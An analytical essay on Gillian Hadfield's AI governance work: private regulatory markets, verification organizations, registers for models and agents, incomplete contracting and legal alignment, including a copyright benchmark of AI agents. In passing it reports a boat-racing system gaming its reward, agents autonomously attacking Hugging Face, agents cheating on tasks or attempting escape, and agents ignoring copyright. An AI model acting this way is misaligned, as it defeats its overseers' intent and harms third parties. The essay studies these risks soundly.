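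A company may well prefer the regulator that demands the least of it. Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously and examine credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, while American financial rules came to rely increasingly on the ratings. In the 2008 crisis, whole classes of mortgage-backed securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield blame weak competition, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominate the market, and a lack of oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission had protected the agencies from lawsuits over their ratings, and a 2006 law forbade it to regulate their methods.

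Hadfield and Clark's own evidence casts doubt on whether more competition would keep private regulators from being too lenient. They cite a study by Baghai and Becker which found that, after errors damaged its reputation, S&P recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. More competition would help only if the government could tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. That may be harder in AI than in finance, where borrowers default often enough to check ratings against outcomes.

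The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen when a government does not adequately check the work of those who regulate on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing choose and manage the employees who certified its aircraft for the agency. A 2015 government investigation found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 such people at manufacturers but had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Clark and Hadfield argue that their proposal differs because Boeing was regulating itself, whereas staff at an independent company would not take orders from the managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. Independence would have removed that conflict of interest, but the company would still have had a financial reason to please Boeing, a very large customer.

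Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three AI developers could hardly sustain a competitive regulatory market, because each private regulator needs several customers and must be able to lose some of them. With six developers and five regulators, most regulators would have a single customer and could not risk offending it. A global market and limits on market share would help in fields with many companies, such as hiring software, but they cannot increase the number of companies that build the most advanced models.

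Private regulators might also be captured, coming to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Hadfield and Clark answer that government regulators are captured too. They repeat Hadfield's point that a few regulators are easier to watch than many companies, and add that competitors have a reason to report one another for cheating. Officials still have to act on the reports, and England's Legal Services Board was slow to act even with only eight regulators to watch. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

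### Paying regulators to stay alert

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government could keep private regulators from becoming careless. In their model, two AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. Before the race, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. A careful regulator may catch an unsafe company and slow it down, but it earns less than a careless regulator, which catches none. The companies can see which kind they face, and some behave safely only when the regulator is careful. The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies, and members of each group tend to copy those who earn more.

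In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave well under a careful regulator, who then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators learn to save the cost of testing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend what they call "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator an amount *g* for each company, and takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe one. Suppose that companies are safe only when watched carefully. A careful regulator then earns *r*<sub>H</sub> + *g*, where *r*<sub>H</sub> is its profit without the payment. A careless one earns *r*<sub>L</sub> + *gp*<sub>L</sub>², where *r*<sub>L</sub> is its higher profit and *p*<sub>L</sub> its chance of catching an unsafe company. Being careful pays if

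*g* > (*r*<sub>L</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>²).

If careless regulators never catch anyone, *p*<sub>L</sub> is zero, and the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing. With such a payment, many regulators in the model become careful and many companies become safe, though not all do.

Bova and colleagues also use the model to compare this market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe ones. The government deters more unsafe behaviour where safety is worth the delay, but it also slows companies down where society would prefer them to take the risk. Private regulators mostly give up in those cases, so the market does better overall. This advantage depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, regulatory markets become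 more valuable, but excessive regulation matters much less, so the market's main advantage over direct regulation shrinks for the kind of AI that people fear most. Hadfield and Clark would answer that a government could not match the private regulators' skill.

The model also leaves out the race to the bottom, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more to regulators who seem likely to judge them favourably. Their scheme needs a government that can independently find what a regulator has missed.

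### From private regulators to verifiers

In 2024 a workshop in Toronto brought together 33 experts on regulatory markets. Since then most attempts to adopt regulatory markets have come from American legislators, who usually use the term "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). IVOs check whether AI developers meet a standard, and have less power over them than Hadfield's private regulators would. Fathom, a non-profit for which Hadfield is a senior adviser, has promoted the idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom based its model legislation on a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball.

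Fathom sponsored California's bill SB 813. An early version would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom (2026) announced on 31 August that the legislature had passed the bill the night before. By October, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* listed it among the year's new laws. The final version requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. The framework is voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting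 audits. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as reflecting many of its recommendations.

Other states have adopted different pieces of the model. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an annual independent audit, the Transparency Coalition reports, and Virginia has told a commission to recommend how to license auditors. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California and Connecticut approve verifiers but do not require developers to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. These IVOs would audit how a company manages its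 risks, whereas Hadfield and Clark want governments to judge results.

Critics object mainly to who pays. AI Frontiers argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay will be tempted to lower their standards. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Independent investigations are expensive even without a formal market. Stan reported that the evaluation group METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for the use of their models, to investigate the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI, to which the Transparency Coalition attributes the attack, paid for the tokens. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.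 Insurance would not solve this problem, because insurers would need such tests as much as verifiers would.

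## Registering AI systems and building AI that follows law

When *Rules for a Flat World* came out in paperback in 2020, Hadfield added a prologue on AI and widened her focus from regulatory markets, which govern companies, to include how machines themselves can fit into human systems of rules. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview about the new edition, she explained that machine learning lets a computer work out for itself how to do a task, so it may do something its designers never intended or find ways around the rules they write for it. She had begun to study how people decide what is acceptable and enforce those decisions, in the hope of steering machines by similar means. Her later work covers both the law surrounding AI systems and their design.

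### Registering models

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a PNAS article, that governments need registers of AI before they can regulate it well. The Qin rulers of China imposed surnames on their subjects from the fourth century BC, and governments now register land, companies, cars and pesticides. Until late 2022, governments could see AI well enough because it came inside familiar products, such as banks' credit-decision software. Large language models are harder to see because people can use them for almost anything and developers keep most of their methods secret. Regulators also cannot take apart a model that stays on the developer's computers the way they can buy and crash a car.

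In July 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. The threshold for registration would start just above the size of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available. A developer would disclose the model's size, the computing power and data behind it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, penalise fraud or serious omissions, and use what it learned to decide what, if anything, to regulate.

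Buyers would do much of the enforcement. Businesses that buy a model or its services would face penalties if they failed to check the register, much as an employer must check that a new worker may legally work in the country and a bank must check a company's registration before lending to it. Developers, including foreign ones, would then have to register to find customers. The duty to check also creates what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and businesses would have to stop using them. This would work fastest if a customer's software checked the register every time it called the model.

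Hadfield accepts that governments must weigh the burden of disclosure against its benefits, but she expects the burden to be small, since a well-run developer should already have the information. That is plausible for a few large developers. Suspending a model could be a much greater burden on their customers, because it would interrupt service to all of them at once. A government might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on, although those customers could move to a rival.

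Evasion is a bigger problem. Hadfield left open whether a business that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own computers should have to check the register. When she wrote the article in mid-2025, she considered such models too small to count as frontier models because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That premise no longer holds, as the best open-weight models have far surpassed GPT-4. If the government suspended one of them, copies would keep running wherever people ignored the order.

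The article also notes that the United States had no register specific to AI, while China registered algorithms and chatbots. California's register under AB 1405 covers AI auditors rather than models.

### Agents that someone can sue

AI agents raise a different problem, which is whom to hold responsible. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) discusses a test devised by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. An agent passes if it can use a $100,000 investment to make $1 million on an online retail platform in a few months. To do so, it might sign supply contracts, set prices and hire people. If it sells faulty goods, the obvious person for a customer to sue is the user who set it to work, but the customer may be unable to find that user because no specific rule requires users to identify themselves. Courts also rarely hold people responsible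 for what they could not have foreseen, and nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do.

Hadfield would therefore give each agent a registered identity and require anyone who deals with it to check its registration. Legislatures could make the user or the developer liable for everything the agent does, and the register would show where to send the legal papers. Companies already name someone to receive lawsuits in the same way, so nobody has to track down their shareholders. Private registers could help, but they bind only their own members, and an agent may harm someone who never joined.

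Legislatures might also let people sue the agent itself by making it a "legal person", which, like a corporation, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield thinks agents may come to need this status for the same reasons corporations did. Tracing every deal back to the people behind it is expensive, and it can be unreasonable to hold one person liable for another's unforeseeable acts. An agent would need assets or insurance to pay damages. Hadfield does not claim that agents can suffer. She told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that if robots ever get rights, it will be because rights make a society's rules work better.

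In the PNAS article she still called it an open question whether such independent agents were feasible. The agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, needed constant supervision, and users had to enter their own card details for every purchase. This premise is now out of date too. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face autonomously. They also cite findings by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700 per cent.

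Their article draws on a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, hosted in August 2026. The 25 participants designed an identifier rather like a licence plate. An agent registers with a third party that knows who is responsible for it, while everyone else sees only a pseudonym. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the name through a legal process. A separate profile lists the model behind the agent and what its user has authorised it to do. Because agents can split, copy themselves and merge, the system must also track which agents each one came from.

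In this design, a business may choose not to check an agent's identity. The scheme needs no new law, so industry could start at once, but it would be much harder to enforce than the PNAS proposal, because suspending an agent's registration achieves little if its trading partners don't have to check it. Hadfield and colleagues would compensate by asking for more in risky cases, such as when an agent opens a bank account or rents AI chips.

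They also want AI companies to publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave in use. The cards could cover misuse by customers, cheating on tasks and attempts by agents to escape. To stop rogue agents from accumulating wealth, governments could restrict their access to payment systems. Agents might then turn to cryptocurrencies, so developers could train them to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person explicitly tells them to make one. But this training would not stop criminals who train their own agents.

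Legal personhood has become a practical question. Argentina's congress is considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies that people own but agents run, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious here than she was in the PNAS article. They think existing liability and company law may be enough. They also think owners might use an agent to escape liability, for instance by giving it just enough money to trade, so that its victims would have nothing to collect. That risk would depend largely on how strictly the law enforced the requirement for assets or insurance.

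### Contracts that cannot foresee everything

Registration mostly helps after an agent has done harm. Hadfield's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, aims to prevent such harm. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score by circling targets and never finished the race.

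Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps in reward functions are largely unavoidable, as they are in contracts. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop. People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, and because courts could not verify some facts. Designers of reward functions also lack foresight and money, and they do not yet know how to teach a machine some goals.

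Economists have studied how to deal with incomplete contracts. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test results may lead them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, a designer might reward a self-driving car less for speed if consideration for other drivers is hard to reward.

The paper's main idea comes from legal scholarship. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she knows that her community has norms about breaking things and that courts, employers and neighbours will read those norms into her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment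 will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

They do not think designers can simply load a list of norms into the robot. If the boxes hold medical equipment for dying patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. The robot would have to work out what the community would say in each new case, an ability that Hadfield later called "normative competence". The worker also has reasons to care about the answer, such as her wages, her reputation and a sense of shame. A robot that could predict the community's verdict would still need a reason to act on it, and the paper does not show how to give it one.

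### What pointless rules are good for

A machine that learns norms by watching people will encounter many that seem pointless. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone else, even if the rule matters a great deal to the group.

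Their model builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory that order depends on ordinary people's willingness to punish wrongs. Each simulated group has 100 members, some of whom always punish violations while the others never do. The computer pairs members at random and makes one a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers also lose a small amount in every encounter to show that they are punishers.

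Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers, but nobody knows the share. A member who has counted *α* punishers and *β* others estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as *α*/(*α* + *β*), and leaves for good once staying no longer seems worthwhile. Silly rules add encounters without reducing the number of important ones. If 90 per cent of encounters involve silly rules, members see ten encounters for every important one and learn about their group much faster.

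Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups under each set of conditions. At first, 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, as if each had already counted 30 punishers and 20 others. Silly rules were then only a burden, and groups with many of them collapsed more often. Next, the researchers kept the share at 60 per cent but made members less sure of it by setting the starting counts at 1.2 and 0.8. Members still estimated the share at 60 per cent, but a few bad encounters could now drive them out of a good group. When silly rules were only a small burden and came up in 90 per cent of encounters, about three-quarters of groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were rarer, even the surviving groups lost most of their members. Finally, the researchers cut the true share of punishers to 40 per cent, so that people were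 better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

These results hold only if silly rules take little effort to follow and enforce. They also depend on the assumption that anyone who punishes silly violations will punish important ones. In real life, a person may be strict about dress and relaxed about fraud. Enforcing the dress code would then give others false reassurance.

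The model suggests that an AI system should learn which rules matter most, so that it breaks the silly ones first when it cannot obey them all. But if many AI systems ignored silly rules, people might lose a useful sign of whether their group still enforces its norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave that question open.

A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), used agents that learn by trial and error. As Hadfield described it to Hear This Idea, the agents never learned on their own to avoid a poisonous berry, because they fell ill too long after eating it. A taboo on the berry can help, since punishment comes at once. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the agents learned more quickly to enforce both. They ate fewer poisonous berries and punished one another less overall. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses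 48 silly norms, such as writing more than 400 words, to test whether language models can learn a rule from a community's interactions without being told it.

### Asking AI to follow the law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the law. Noam Kolt and Nicholas Caputo led the paper, and Hadfield is one of its seventeen authors. The paper distinguishes legal alignment from regulation, which places duties on the companies that build and use AI.

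Kolt and colleagues suggest three directions for research. The first is to have AI systems follow the content of law. A system that builds a website, for example, would respect copyright as a human designer must, whether or not the law formally applies to machines. The second is to adapt the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, so that a system could apply an instruction such as "uphold fairness" more consistently. The third is to borrow from legal relationships. Agency law, for example, sets out when an employee must ask for clarification and when she may delegate her work.

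Kolt and colleagues argue for using law mainly because of its legitimacy. AI companies now write most of the principles that their models follow, with little public input, and using law would narrow this democratic deficit. Kolt and colleagues also want models registered and systems identified so that researchers can monitor how AI deals with the law.

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested whether AI agents obey copyright law without close guidance. Eleven models had to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor pitches. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright. The two kinds looked alike, so an agent had to open a file's description to tell them apart. The models completed over 98 per cent of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of website tasks in which people and some of the models chose a copyrighted picture.

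| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |

When nobody mentioned copyright, Llama-4-Scout did no better than someone choosing blindly, who would break the law about half the time. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the description. In others it saw the copyright notice but assumed that the user had already paid. When told not to worry about licences, the open-weight models became less careful, but the closed models became more careful, perhaps because the instruction brought the subject up.

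The models date from December 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems now. The human comparison is also rough, because 176 people were split across twelve combinations of task and instruction, leaving only about fifteen for each figure. But the experiment shows that an agent can be capable of obeying the law and still fail to check, even when a lawful picture is readily available.

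Answering most legal questions is harder than reading a copyright notice. Law is often vague, and it varies between countries. An agent may run on a server in one country, serve a user in another, and harm someone in a third. Kolt and colleagues reply that courts already have principles for deciding whose law applies, and that all rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, including those that AI companies write. Law at least has precedents and methods of interpretation for dealing with ambiguity.

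A system might also obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, as the boat did with its score. Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems to use accepted legal reasoning, or even to treat law as a standard to live up to rather than a penalty to avoid. The second suggestion describes a goal more than a method. They acknowledge that developers could end up training systems to break the law in ways that tests miss. They point out that lawyers also exploit loopholes, and they recommend adversarial testing.

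An AI system that always obeyed the law could also cause harm. Many laws were written on the assumption that the authorities would not enforce them every time, and most people would forgive a driver who speeds to a hospital. Kolt and colleagues also hold that an AI system must not carry out laws that support slavery or genocide. They acknowledge that letting it choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as a possible guide. Someone would still have to decide when those rights override a national law. If the developer decided, the approach would lose much of the legitimacy that is a reason to have AI follow law.

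The programme is also hard to reconcile with *Rules for a Flat World*. In the 2020 interview Hadfield called legal systems "broken" and said that they could not handle the complexity of current technology. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage of legal alignment in the fact that existing legal processes will update its target "automatically", but she thinks these processes cannot keep up. Kolt and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, although it matters less if law is only a minimum standard, as they maintain.

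Some of her complaints also apply less to machines than to people, since a model can easily read a long statute that no ordinary citizen would attempt. Her own theory also gives a reason to follow imperfect law, because people can coordinate around a shared verdict that few of them would have chosen. Neither point helps when the law does not yet cover what an agent is doing, or when even lawyers cannot tell what a rule requires.
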